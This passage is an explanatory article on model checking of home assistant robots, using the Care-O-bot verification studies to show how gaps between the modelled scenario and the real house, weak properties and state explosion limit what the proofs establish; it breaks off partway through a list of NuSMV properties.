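# Formal verification of home robots and the gap between the modelled scenario and the real house

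## What model checking proves, and about what

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Model checking is the form researchers most often apply to robots. A program called a model checker automatically searches every run of a model of the system and reports whether the requirement holds in all of them. The first publications on the method appeared in 1981. Engineers adopted it for embedded systems and communication protocols, and researchers have since used it on driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and robots that help people at home.

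A home robot that reminds a resident to take medicine or warns that a door is open often picks its next action by explicit rules written by a programmer, which makes it a natural candidate for model checking. Tests try those rules on some sequences of events, whereas a model checker can try them on every sequence the model contains. But people write the model, including the part that represents the house and its occupants, and the proof doesn't cover any event they leave out. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), lists a robot's interaction with an unstructured environment among the most prominent challenges in verifying it. The survey also notes that homes, unlike nuclear sites and airspace, have no strong certification requirements for robots, so developers are left to supply whatever evidence will earn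 people's trust.

### States, runs and properties

A state is a snapshot: the value, at one moment, of everything that the model tracks. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, a textbook chapter, defines a transition system by a set Q of states, a subset I of initial states, a set E of action labels, and a relation δ made up of triples (q, e, q′), each meaning that action e can lead from state q to state q′. A run starts in I and follows transitions for ever. (A model of something that stops, such as a day, gets a dummy step that repeats the last state.)

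A state often has several transitions leading out of it. This is called nondeterminism, and it is useful for modelling whatever the robot does not control, such as whether the resident goes to the kitchen or the bedroom next. The model assigns no probabilities to these transitions, and the checker explores all of them. The environment model is the part of the model that represents everything except the robot's own decision-making. The scenario is the whole modelled situation, including the place, people, time period and possible events.

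A property is a requirement written in logic so that a model checker can test it. Temporal logic adds operators for time. G p ("always p") is true of a run if p holds in every state, and F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds in at least one. G(p ⇒ F q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later. Merz's running example is a lift controller. One requirement is that the lift never leaves the range of existing floors, and another is that every call from the first floor eventually brings the lift there.

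The rule about the range of floors is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The rule about calls is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A finite part of a run is enough to refute a safety property, since the bad event happens at a definite point. Refuting a liveness property takes an endless run, such as a loop in which the lift never reaches the first floor, because after any finite part the good event may still come. (Modellers often add fairness assumptions to exclude endless runs that they consider unrealistic.) Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot eventually reminds the resident" is a liveness property, but "the robot has reminded the resident by the end of the six o'clock hour" is a safety property, because a run up to the end of that hour is enough to refute it.

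To check a property of the form G p, where p describes a single state, the checker keeps a record of the states it has found and a queue of those it has yet to examine. It takes a state from the queue, tests p there, and adds to both the record and the queue every successor not already in the record. If p fails, the checker returns the path to that state, called a counterexample. If the queue becomes empty, p holds in every state that any run can reach. The search always ends if the number of states is finite.

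### A robot that gives one reminder

In an invented example, a robot's only job is to remind a resident to take her medicine. It does so at 5 p.m. if she is at home, and otherwise tries again at 6. The model covers the hours 4, 5 and 6 and two places, the kitchen and the bedroom. The resident may be in either place at each hour. Each state records the hour, her location and, after any action the robot takes in that hour, whether it has reminded her. The property is G(hour is 6 ⇒ reminded).

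Two places at each of three hours make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible days. The resident is in at 5 on all eight, so the robot always reminds her at 5 and the property passes. This is a proof because the check covers every possible day.

If the scenario adds "out" as a third location and the robot's rule stays the same, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible days. The robot fails on the 3 days when the resident is out at both 5 and 6, one for each place she could be at 4. The checker reports a failure and returns one of these days, for instance kitchen at 4, out at 5, out at 6.

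The robot does not speak at 6 in any of the two-room model's 8 days, so half of the rule never applies. This was a clue that something was missing from the model. In the tutorial overview *Model Checking*, Merz recommends "sanity checks" of this sort, in which the modeller uses the checker to find out whether certain runs are possible.

A yes/no verdict does not measure how rare the failing days are. Suppose the resident has a 0.1 probability of being out at each hour, independently of the other hours. She is then out at both 5 and 6 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which comes to three or four missed reminders a year. Probabilistic model checking calculates such figures, exactly or numerically, for models with stated probabilities. The fraction of failing days, 3 in 27, would equal the probability of failure only if the resident were equally likely to be in the kitchen, in the bedroom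 or out. A further attempt at 7 would cut the failure probability to 0.001, but the verdict would still be "fails" because she could be out at all three hours.

The result depends on the probabilities entered in the model. Someone who is out at 5 is often still out at 6. If half of the five o'clock absences last until 6, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times the earlier figure. Any event left out of the model in effect has probability zero. Luckcuck and colleagues make this point about a probabilistic model of a home assistant's surroundings. The checker explores only behaviour whose probability the modeller has encoded, so unforeseen situations can still do harm. The same limit applies when the software generates the robot's behaviour as well as checking it, because that behaviour is guaranteed correct only for the modelled probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking*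 (2025), a survey of the technique, describes a clear recent trend towards generating a policy, the rule for what to do in each situation, directly from a formal statement of the desired behaviour.

### From the model to the house

A proof about the model also applies to the house if every real run, described in the model's vocabulary, is a run of the model. Let R be the set of real runs described this way, M the set of runs of the model, and P the set of all state sequences that satisfy the property. When the model passes, the model checker has shown that M ⊆ P. If R ⊆ M is also true, then R ⊆ P, and the property holds in the house. The search provides no evidence for R ⊆ M, which is a claim about a particular house and the people in it, and needs evidence from them.

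The condition includes the words "in the model's vocabulary" because a model can be coarse without being wrong. A resident is "out" whether she is in hospital, at the shops or on a train. She can also walk back and forth between the kitchen and bedroom during the hour, because the model records only where she is on the hour. But the two-room model fails the condition if she is out at 5, because it has no description for that.

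The same reasoning shows how verdicts travel between environment models. Call one model wider than another if it contains all of the other's runs and some more, with the same robot in both. The 8 days of the two-room model are all among the 27. A property that holds on every one of 27 days must hold on any 8 of them, so a pass in the wider model implies a pass in the narrower one. The reverse does not follow, as the example showed. (This applies to properties that every run must satisfy, such as those built from G and F. "It is always possible to return to the start" asserts that certain runs exist, and narrowing a model can make it false.)

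A failure in a wide model may not be possible in the real house. If a carer visits every day at 6 and the resident is always home for the visit, none of the 3 failing days ever happens, so the counterexample exists only in the model. Merz calls such counterexamples spurious and notes that they often suggest how to improve the model. Here the modeller could add the carer's visit, if it is reliable enough.

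In Merz's tutorial, the modelled environment for the Needham–Schroeder protocol is permissive in one respect and restrictive in others. The protocol is an exchange of three encrypted messages by which two parties convince each other of their identity. Merz gave the honest parties fixed scripts but let the intruder intercept messages, replay them, or assemble new ones from anything learnt so far. The model checker SPIN found an attack in a fraction of a second. The underlying flaw had gone unnoticed for some 17 years before researchers first found it, also by model checking. To keep the search feasible, however, Merz limited the network to three parties, each honest party to one protocol run, and the intruder's memory to one message. The search would therefore have missed errors that arise when several runs interfere, and when the repaired protocol passed, Merz noted that this did not prove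 it correct.

The most obvious reason a proof about a home robot does not carry over to the real house is that the model leaves out an event, such as the resident going out. Another is that an action's real effect differs from its modelled effect. The model sets "reminded" to true when the robot speaks, even though the resident may be in the shower and not hear it. A modeller can allow for this by letting each reminder be either heard or unheard, but then even the two-room model fails. Its 8 days, with two outcomes each, give 16 runs, and in 8 of them the resident hears nothing because the rule does not make the robot try again once it has spoken. Roboticists call mismatches between modelled or simulated behaviour and physical behaviour the reality gap.

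Missing events and wrong effects both break the condition R ⊆ M. A property that misstates the requirement causes problems even when the condition holds. Suppose that the resident took her tablets at 4:30 and the robot, which cannot detect this, reminds her at 5. The modeller's property is satisfied because it covers only reminders, but she may take a double dose when her doctor wanted her to take the medicine once.

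Whether a mishap counts as an error in the model or in the property can depend on what one word in the model means. Suppose the robot plays a reminder and the resident doesn't hear it. If "reminded" means that the resident heard the message, the model is wrong about the effect of playing it. If "reminded" means only that the robot played the message, the model is accurate and the property is too weak.

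In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for software in general, prompted by the growth of code written by AI agents. Their requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and what the written requirements state. Their model gap is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one, including events the model omits and effects it gets wrong. They add an evaluation gap, which occurs when a check accepts a program that breaks its requirements within the model, as can happen with an incomplete set of tests. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two. They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can in general certify that those two are closed, because adding detail to a model extends what it covers without showing that nothing important is left out.

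They do allow for bounded cases, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement (the right sum, modulo 256) can be stated exactly. Both gaps can close there, but only for the arithmetic. Timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need an extended model, which could have gaps of its own. No one has a comparable list of inputs for a house. Some models of a house are still better than others. Adding "out" to the two-room model lets it cover more real days, which is worthwhile even if no one can show that it is the last improvement needed.

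### Why scenarios stay small

Wider models can give stronger proofs, but a model can't include everything because the number of states grows rapidly as variables and choices are added. This growth is called state explosion.

Many days pass through the same state, and the checker examines each state only once, so a large number of runs is not in itself a problem. In the reminder model with "out", the 27 days share 10 reachable states. If the day lasted fifteen hours, there would be 3^15, or 14,348,907, possible days, but at most 15 × 3 × 2 = 90 states. The difficulty comes from tracking more things, because each one multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. Adding twenty yes/no facts about the house, such as whether the hall light is on or a visitor is present, would raise the upper limit from 90 to about 94 million.

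Merz's lift shows this growth in an actual tool. The model has one process for the lift and one for the passengers at each floor. To check two simple safety assertions, SPIN explored 6,151 states with four floors, 35,721 with five and 194,556 with six. With six floors, checking the liveness property about calls from the first floor took 77 seconds, compared with 10 for the assertions. Merz puts the overall increase at about a factor of ten per floor. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast could check a model with one more floor in the same time. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a home assistant robot, the Care-O-bot, whose model needed about 10,000 megabytes of memory to check each safety property.

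Modellers therefore make their models smaller. Leaving out an event may break the condition on which the proof depends, but merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways, a form of abstraction, can preserve it. The reminder robot's rule depends only on whether the resident is in, so the kitchen and the bedroom can become a single location, "in". The merged model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 days, as many as the original two-room model, but they represent all 27 days of the larger one. The property fails on 2 of the 8. In less simple cases, merging can cause spurious failures, because a merged state may permit combinations that the detailed model ruled out.

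Another way to reduce computation is to give up exhaustive search. Statistical model checking generates many random runs and estimates the probability that a property holds, with a stated margin of error. For the reminder robot with independent absences, 10,000 random days would include about 100 failures, and the estimate would usually fall within 0.002 of the true failure probability of 0.01. *AS2FM* (2025) applies the technique to robots built on the ROS 2 software framework and presents it as a way to address the shortage of methods for validating complex robots as a whole. The technique works poorly for rare failures, because 10,000 random days will most likely include no instance of a failure that happens on one day in a million.

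### What robot verification has covered

Luckcuck and colleagues searched the literature in May 2018 and found 63 papers within their scope, published from 2007 onwards. Of these, 32 used model checking, three used theorem proving (in which software helps a specialist construct a proof), and three used runtime monitoring, which tracks the robot's behaviour while it works. State-transition models were the most common way to describe the system (33 papers), and temporal logic was the most common way to write its properties (27 papers).

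The survey is less encouraging about environment models. Some studies examined a robot's decisions and ignored its surroundings. Others assumed that the surroundings were static and known before the robot arrived, which the survey describes as often neither possible nor feasible. A third approach assumes that a component turns sensor readings into simple statements, and starts the model from those statements. It often still assumes a static, known world. The survey excluded detailed models of human behaviour as "beyond the current capabilities of formal methods".

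There is some evidence that crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried to reproduce 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation, and succeeded with all but one. Luckcuck and colleagues tentatively suggest that low-fidelity formal models might do as well. However, the experiment started from bugs that the field test had already found, so it doesn't measure how many failures a crude model would miss when nobody knows what to look for.

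*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the earlier survey, covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appears in 130 of them, state-transition models in 117, ordinary temporal logic in 90 and probabilistic temporal logic in a further 21. Runtime verification is the second most common single method after model checking, with 24 papers, and its use has grown substantially since 2013. The search terms explicitly named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have favoured them over other methods. Azaiez and colleagues also warn against a direct comparison with the earlier survey because the searches differed. As in the earlier survey, the difficulties they list include scalability and an environment that changes in ways that are hard to capture in full.

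## A home assistant checked against four models of its resident

The Care-O-bot, made by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, is a mobile robot designed to help people at home. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015, in print 2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues modelled the robot's decision rules and checked four properties. They then changed the model of the robot's resident three times, aiming for more realism each time, and repeated the checks. All sixteen checks passed. The robot's rules stayed the same throughout, so the study shows directly what a richer environment model adds to a proof.

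### The house, the robot and its rules

The University of Hertfordshire uses a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield, called the Robot House, for experiments with people and robots. More than 50 sensors detect things like an open fridge door, a flushing toilet, a person on a chair, or a television drawing power. The Care-O-bot has an arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice, and the resident can choose options for it on a tablet.

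Standard robot software handles driving. It locates the robot with laser range-finders, plans a path and avoids obstacles. Webster and colleagues verified only the layer above this, which decides what the robot should do next, such as going to the kitchen or announcing that the fridge door is open.

That layer consists of 31 default rules in a database, to which users can add their own. Each rule has a guard, which is a true-or-false condition, and a list of actions the robot carries out when the guard is true. *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, a two-part set of lecture slides by Dixon, a co-author of the article, explains how the robot chooses between rules. In general it follows only one at a time. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 90, and the robot picks the eligible rule with the highest priority. Some rules are interruptible, so the robot can abandon them partway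 through if a higher-priority rule becomes eligible.

### One rule, from database to model checker

One of the rules lowers the robot's tray. Its guard uses two database queries to check whether variable 500 ("tray is raised") and variable 504 ("tray is empty") both equal 1. If they do, the robot turns its light yellow to show that it is moving, lowers the tray, waits for the movement to finish and turns the light white. The rule then sets variable 500 to 0 and variable 501 ("tray is lowered") to 1 because the command has finished, without measuring the tray's position.

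Webster and colleagues rewrote each rule in IF–THEN form and then in Brahms, a language for simulating people, robots and software that work together. NASA has used Brahms to model teams of astronauts and robots. Every participant in a Brahms model is an agent with beliefs, which are stored values describing itself, the other agents and the surroundings. An agent's behaviour comes from workframes, each of which lists what the agent does when it believes a given condition is true. The tray rule became a workframe with the same two conditions and the same actions in the same order. Most rules needed one workframe, but a rule that involved asking the resident a question needed extra ones for the answers.

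This translation reduces physical actions to placeholders. Lowering the tray is a named action with a duration, driving to the kitchen changes the robot's recorded location, and neither can fail. The Brahms scheduler finds which agent's current action will end first, moves the clock to that moment and lets the agents choose again.

Brahms can simulate only one run at a time, so Webster and colleagues used BrahmsToPromela to translate the model into PROMELA, the input language of the model checker SPIN, for an exhaustive search. SPIN has been publicly available since 1991, and engineers have used it on flood barriers, telephone switches and space missions. To check a property, SPIN builds an automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the property. It then searches the model and the automaton together for a run that both allow, which would be a counterexample.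 The number of states in the search therefore depends on both the property and the model.

Each translation step could introduce an error, and nobody has formally proved the translation correct. Brahms is proprietary, so the translator's developers had to write a mathematical description of the language without seeing its source code. According to Dixon, the developers worked with the designer of Brahms, discussed the description with NASA engineers, compared SPIN's simulations with those of Brahms, and checked properties whose answers they already knew.

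Dixon also says that the first Brahms model left out the priorities and interruptions of the robot's rules. The 2015 article does not report adding them. The article's workframes for lowering the tray and for offering to watch television both have priority 10, but the corresponding rules in the database have priorities of 0 and 30. The model of the robot is therefore an approximation, as is the model of its surroundings.

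### Four properties

The properties use an operator B for belief, so that B_robot x means "the robot believes x". In words and in temporal logic, they are:

1. Whenever the robot believes that the resident has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there. G(B_robot(B_resident goToKitchen) ⇒ F B_robot(location = kitchen))
2. Whenever the robot believes that the resident has told it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there. G(B_robot(B_resident goToSofa) ⇒ F B_robot(location = sofa))
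3. Suppose the house's sensor system believes that the sofa has been occupied for at least an hour and that the television is using more than 10 watts, and the robot believes that it has not yet offered to watch television. Then the robot eventually goes to the sofa and makes the offer. G((B_house sofaOccupiedOneHour ∧ B_house tvPower > 10 ∧ B_robot ¬asked) ⇒ F(B_robot location = sofa ∧ B_robot asked))
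4. Whenever it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due. G(B_clock time = 5 p.m. ⇒ F B_robot medicineDue)

The first two properties come from a general requirement that the robot follow instructions. The third is meant to keep the resident socially active, and the fourth comes from the requirement to remind the resident about medicine at the right time. Webster and colleagues assume that all sensors are accurate, so every agent believes whatever is true in the model.

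All four properties have the form G(p ⇒ F q), so they are liveness properties, and none of them rules out a harmful action. Dixon's example of a safety property, that the robot never lowers its tray unless the tray is empty, would suit this robot. Webster and colleagues conclude that their models give some assurance that the robot is "safe for use by a single person". That claim is stronger than the four properties can support if "safe" has its everyday meaning.

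The one-hour condition in the third property limits when the robot must make its offer. Contrary to a footnote, it doesn't keep the robot from making the offer more than once an hour. A robot that asked every five minutes could still satisfy the property.

### The first scenario

The first scenario covers one resident from noon to 9 p.m. Each hour, the resident does one of six things: sits down to watch television, moves to the living room, moves to the kitchen, sends the robot to the kitchen, sends it to the living room, or does nothing. At 5 p.m. the resident needs to take medicine.

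The resident's choice each hour is nondeterministic. In Brahms, the resident has five workframes, one for each option except doing nothing. The simulator tries them in order of priority, and each takes effect with a set probability. If none does, the resident does nothing that hour. A simulation therefore picks one option at random, whereas SPIN explores all of them. Six options in each of nine hours give 6^9, or just over 10 million, possible sequences of choices. SPIN nevertheless needed only 302,160 states and about 10 seconds for properties 1, 2 and 4. Property 3 has a more complicated automaton and took 576,317 states and 18 seconds. All four properties passed.

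The resident in the model always accepts the robot's offer to watch television. On the real tablet, the resident can also send the robot back to its charger or tell it to carry on with what it was doing. The search never explores what the robot does after either of these answers to the offer.

Webster and colleagues call this environment model simple and say it leaves out events such as the resident going to bed or leaving the house, the doorbell ringing, or another person coming in. In an earlier version of the study, *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) had already suggested the doorbell and the second person as future work. That version had a shorter day, ending at 6 p.m.

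### Three models built from a log

To make the resident more realistic, Webster and colleagues used a record of someone living in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours in May 2013. Software converted the sensor readings into a log of 569 entries, each giving an activity, whether it was starting or finishing, and the time. The activities included being in bed, preparing a hot drink, watching television and running water in a sink.

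The log already contains some interpretation. The software interprets pressure on the bed as "in bed", and records "sleeping" if the bedroom lamp has also been off for at least five seconds. Someone lying awake in the dark would count as asleep. That may not matter for the robot's purposes, but a model built from the log reflects the software's assumptions as well as the resident's habits.

The first new model replayed the log exactly. If the resident began preparing food and a hot drink at 9:07:06 a.m., so did the modelled resident. The complete log produced more than 500 workframes. Brahms could simulate them in 10 seconds, but the PROMELA translation needed more than the 255 symbolic names that SPIN allows. Webster and colleagues could check at most the first 21 hours, about a fifth of the log. A replay has no choices, so the search never needed more than 114,501 states, and state explosion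 was not the obstacle.

The article's timestamps show that the log began at 11:03 p.m. on 19 May, when the person went to bed. The 21-hour log therefore ended at about 8 p.m. the next day and included 5 p.m. only once, so the replay tested property 4 on a single afternoon.

The replay may not have tested Properties 1 and 2. A property of the form G(p ⇒ F q) passes automatically if p never happens, and p here is an instruction to the robot. When Webster and colleagues built their next model, they had to add four options from the first scenario that were missing from the log. If the two instructions to the robot were among them, the replayed resident never gave either one. A sanity check of the kind Merz recommends, using SPIN to find out whether any run contains the instruction, would have settled this, but the article reports none.

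The second new model restored nondeterminism. The resident could choose from 26 activities, 22 from the log and four from the first scenario, so activities could happen in orders that the log did not contain. The third new model corrected a mistake that Webster and colleagues noticed in the second, which let the resident do only one thing at a time. In the log, activities overlap. For example, at 5:25 one morning the person entered the bathroom, used the toilet and left, and two activities were in progress at once for just under a minute.

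They dealt with this by treating each combination of activities as a separate activity. A program went through the log, noted which activities were in progress at each recorded time, and turned each of the 133 distinct combinations into an option for the modelled resident. For example, "in the bathroom" was one option and "in the bathroom and using the toilet" was another.

The table gives the lowest and highest figures for the four properties under each model. All the checks ran on one laptop with 16 GB of memory.

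| Model of the resident | States searched | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six options an hour, noon to 9 p.m. | 302,160–576,317 | 9.7–18.0 | 399–410 |
| Replay of the first 21 hours of the log | 45,272–114,501 | 3.3–8.4 | 674–1,463 |
| 26 separate activities | 1,122,836–1,300,161 | 104–111 | 1,118–1,223 |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4,248,201–4,587,998 | 848–872 | 5,354–6,190 |

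For property 1, checking the model with 133 combinations took about 15 times as many states and nearly 90 times as long as checking the first model. SPIN found no violation of any property in any model.

### Whether the search was exhaustive

Webster and colleagues describe model checking as an exhaustive analysis of all possible executions. They note in a footnote that they used "hash compression" in SPIN to save memory. This usually means storing a short numerical fingerprint of each state instead of its full description. If two different states have the same fingerprint, the checker treats the second as already visited and may miss a violation reachable only through it. A counterexample found this way is still genuine, but a pass is no longer strictly a proof. Other kinds of compression keep all the information, so the search remains exhaustive.

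The risk depends on the length of the fingerprint, which the article doesn't give. For the largest search, with about 4.6 million states, random 64-bit fingerprints would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of even one clash. With 32-bit fingerprints, about 2,450 pairs of states would clash. Most of those clashes would probably do no harm, since a checker can often reach the same later states by another route, but it would then be an overstatement to say that the search covered "every possible run".

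The 2014 version needed 10,132 MB of memory for property 1, and the 2015 version needed 399 MB. Compression accounts for most of that saving, but it does not explain well why the number of states fell from 652,573 to 302,160, especially as the modelled day grew from six hours to nine. Lossless compression does not change the number of states, and 32-bit fingerprints would give the same value to only about 50 pairs among 652,573 states. The model or the translator probably also changed between the two versions.

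Compression is probably the least serious reason to doubt these results. A more careful search could remove that doubt without changing the model, but the doubts about what the properties mean and which events were chosen would remain.

### What it means for the medicine to be due

The fourth property concerns medicine reminders, the task that most directly affects the resident's health, but it requires very little of the robot. Its formula mentions only the robot's belief that the medicine is due, although Webster and colleagues write that they have shown that the robot will always remind the person to take medicine at 5 p.m.

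The rules show how far apart these are. Gainer, in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, an undergraduate dissertation supervised by Dixon, prints a set of 31 rules with the same names as those in Dixon's slides. Three of them produce the reminder:

- Before 5 p.m., if the flag "medicine due" is false, the first rule sets it to true.
- From 5 p.m. onwards, if the flag is true, the second rule sends the robot to the sofa area, where it says that it is time for the medicine. The rule then sets the flag to false.
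- After more than a minute, the third rule sends the robot to the sofa area again to ask whether the resident has taken the medicine.

The flag is therefore already true when the clock reaches 5 p.m. Since "eventually" includes the present moment, property 4 holds before the robot has moved or spoken. If someone deleted the second rule, the robot would never give the reminder and the flag would simply stay true, so the property would still pass. (This assumes that the Brahms model keeps the three rules as they are in the database, which is how Webster and colleagues describe most of their translation.)

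Gainer's listing is nearly an example. It marks the second rule as unable to start on its own, and no other rule in the list starts it, so a robot with these settings would never say that it was time for the medicine. Gainer does not explain the setting and notes that the database's contents changed over time, so the setting may not have applied to the robot that Webster and colleagues modelled. But checking their fourth property could not have revealed whether it did.

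A property about the spoken message, such as G(time = 5 p.m. ⇒ F robot says "medicine"), would be stronger, but it still wouldn't show that the resident hears the message. The second rule sends the robot to the sofa area wherever the resident is, so someone in an upstairs bedroom might not hear the robot.

The unneeded reminder in the invented example could also occur here. One of the 133 combinations in the log is sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine. The workframe printed for this combination allows it before 5 p.m. In the third new model, the resident can therefore take medicine with lunch, and property 4 still requires the robot to believe at 5 p.m. that medicine is due. None of the three rules checks whether the resident has already taken it, and no property covers this event, although the household data added it to the model.

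"Eventually" weakens the other three properties. If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen at 1 p.m., the robot still satisfies property 1 if it arrives at 8:50 p.m. Dixon mentions timed logics that can set a deadline, for example that a document must print within five time units. A two-minute deadline on property 1 would be closer to what most people mean by obeying an instruction. The model would also need realistic driving times, because at present a drive is a placeholder that always succeeds.

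The destination is also approximate, because in Gainer's listing the rule for going to the kitchen takes the robot to a spot in the dining room by the kitchen entrance. "Kitchen" in the property must therefore mean that spot. This is harmless if the resident wants something carried on the tray and can walk to the door, but it matters more if the robot is supposed to be beside the cooker.

### Which new events could change the robot's decisions

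Giving the modelled resident 133 options instead of six makes it much more like a person. How much harder the test becomes for the robot depends on whether the robot's rules respond to the new events. The guards in Gainer's listing refer to four kinds of household sensor: the doorbell, the fridge, the television's power use and the sofa seats. Their other conditions concern the time, the robot's location, and flags that the rules set, in some cases after the resident picks an option on the tablet.

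No guard refers to the bathroom, the bed or a hot drink. In the workframes that Webster and colleagues print for activities from the log, only the resident's own beliefs change. Such an activity could still affect the robot indirectly, for example by altering the order or timing of other events. But the rules do not distinguish a resident who is using the toilet from one who is washing up, and a model that merged the two would probably give the same verdicts with far fewer states. Much of the growth from about 300,000 states to over 4 million may therefore represent detail that the robot cannot react to.

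The doorbell is different because the robot does react to it. Two rules that keep track of whether it has rung have priority 80, and the one that announces it has priority 70. The medicine reminder has priority 50 and is interruptible. A caller at 5 p.m. could delay the reminder or cut it short, and this is the kind of conflict that model checking is good at finding. But the first scenario contains no doorbell, and Webster and colleagues don't report adding one to the later models. Without it, the doorbell rules never start. (A separate model of the same rules, written for the model checker NuSMV, allows the doorbell to ring at any moment.)

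Webster and colleagues list four omissions, of which only going to bed clearly appears in a later model, since the log opens with it. They name no activity in which the resident leaves the house or a visitor arrives, and limit their conclusion to a single occupant.

Adding the missing events might not have changed the results, because a wider scenario exposes a fault only if some property can detect it. In the invented reminder example, letting the resident go out was enough to make the property fail. Here it would have made no difference to property 4, because the flag becomes true whether or not anybody is at home, so the robot could speak to an empty living room and still pass.

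The data also come from one person. The 26-activity model lets that person's activities occur in new orders, but it can't supply activities the person never performed. A couple might give the robot conflicting instructions, and a grandchild might press buttons on the tablet. The 133 combinations may not even cover the same person's following week. Webster and colleagues could have checked this by counting the new combinations that appeared each day, but they give only the total. If the count had dropped to nearly zero by the fourth day, there would be some reason to think the list was almost complete for that occupant.

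### The case for using several models

Webster and colleagues present the four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements, enough for a proof of concept, and do not claim that any of their models represents the house completely. They justify changing the model by arguing that the resident is the main source of unpredictability and that each of the four models represents it differently. Each model provides some assurance, and together they provide more. They recommend modelling human behaviour "in as many ways as possible".

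If a property passes in models with sets of runs M1, M2, M3 and M4, it holds for every run in M1 ∪ M2 ∪ M3 ∪ M4. For the result to apply to a real day, that day needs to match a run in only one of the four. Together the models cover more runs than any one of them, because none contains all the others. The replay includes a night, while the first scenario starts at noon. The 26-activity model permits new sequences but no overlaps, and the last model permits overlaps but only those found in the log.

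Using four models adds less assurance than one might expect, because they have so much in common. All four use the same translation of the robot's rules, assume accurate sensors and drives that never fail, and are checked for the same four properties. If the real robot's tray sticks, or a chair blocks its way to the sofa, all four models are wrong in the same way, and passing all four is no better than passing one.

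Evidence about these shared assumptions has to come from outside the models. In the 2014 version, Webster and colleagues said that both the system model and the environment model needed validation before anyone could trust the results, and proposed simulation and experiments with users. The 2015 article suggests that researchers could use the replay by looking at what the physical Care-O-bot did during the 21 hours covered by the checked part of the log, and seeing whether the four properties held. A property that passed in the model but failed in the house would reveal an error in the Brahms model. The article does not report that anyone made this comparison.

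## The same robot with doorbell, fridge and television free to change

Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014), in *The fridge door is open*, translated the Care-O-bot's 31 rules by hand into the input language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker, without using Brahms. In place of a resident, their model has four variables for household sensor readings: whether the television is on, whether the sofa is occupied, whether the fridge door is open and whether the doorbell is ringing. Each can become true or false at any moment. Of the seven properties they checked, three passed and four failed. Two of the failed properties correspond to ones that Webster and colleagues had proved with their 2014 Brahms model.

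### An environment with no resident

Leaving out the resident lets the modelled environment behave in more ways. Four yes/no sensors have 16 combinations of readings, and the model contains every sequence of those combinations. Whoever is in the house and whatever they do, the sensors produce one of these sequences. For these four inputs, a proof therefore needs no evidence about how the household behaves. It doesn't need the sensors to work either, because the model already includes false readings, such as the fridge sensor reporting an open door when the door is shut. The proofs from the Brahms models, by contrast, assumed accurate sensors.

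Some of the runs are unrealistic because, as Dixon points out, the doorbell could ring at every moment or the television could go on and off for ever. She suggests adding the person's location, so that the sofa could become occupied only when the person is near it. That would remove some impossible runs, but with only one person in the model it would also remove runs in which a visitor sits down while the resident is in the kitchen.

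Letting the sensors change freely takes little computation. The model has 130,593 reachable states, about a fifth of the 652,573 that Webster and colleagues needed for their least demanding check in 2014. A free sensor adds only its current reading to each state, so four of them multiply the number of states by at most 16. Modelling a resident with habits takes more computation, because the model must keep track of what has already happened to restrict what happens next.

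Dixon and colleagues attribute the smaller model mainly to translating the rules directly, which avoided Brahms constructs that the rules don't need, and to removing short waits. Gainer automatically generated a NuSMV model from the same rules and obtained the same seven verdicts, but with more reachable states. One reason is that choosing an option on the robot's display changes several variables, which the handwritten model updates in one step and the generated model updates one at a time. The extra states this creates describe nothing new about the house, so the number of states is a poor measure of how much of the world a model covers.

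### Which rule the robot runs

Free sensors can make several rules eligible at once, so the model has to include the robot's way of choosing between them. These are the settings that matter most here:

| Rule | Priority | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the "medicine due" flag before 5 p.m. | 90 | No |
| Record that the doorbell has rung | 80 | No |
| Announce the doorbell | 70 | No |
| Warn that the fridge door is open | 60 | No |
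| Remind the resident about medicine | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen, or go to the sofa | 40 | Yes |
| Offer to watch television | 30 | Yes |
| Raise or lower the tray | 0 | No |

A higher-priority rule can cut short an interruptible rule but not an uninterruptible one. Raising the tray has the lowest possible priority, but it is uninterruptible, so once the robot has started, even the doorbell can't stop it.

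The NuSMV model lists the cases for this choice in order of priority, and NuSMV takes the first one whose condition is true. Another variable records how far the robot has got through the current rule. For the fridge warning, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says "The fridge door is open!" It then cancels any outstanding instruction to go to the charger, the table or the sofa, offers the resident two options on its display, and sets the flag "alerted" to record that it has given the warning.

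### The seven properties

The formulas below use one new operator, X, where X p means that p holds in the next state. "Selected" means that the robot has chosen a rule to run.

1. If the fridge door is open and the robot has not given the warning, it eventually goes to the living room and later says that the door is open. G((open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ F(location = living room ∧ F says fridgeOpen)). **False.**
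2. The same holds if the robot has also selected the fridge warning. G((open ∧ ¬alerted ∧ selected = fridgeWarning) ⇒ F(location = living room ∧ F says fridgeOpen)). **True.**
3. If the resident chooses "go to the kitchen" on the display, the robot eventually gets there. G(choice = kitchen ⇒ F location = kitchen). **False.**
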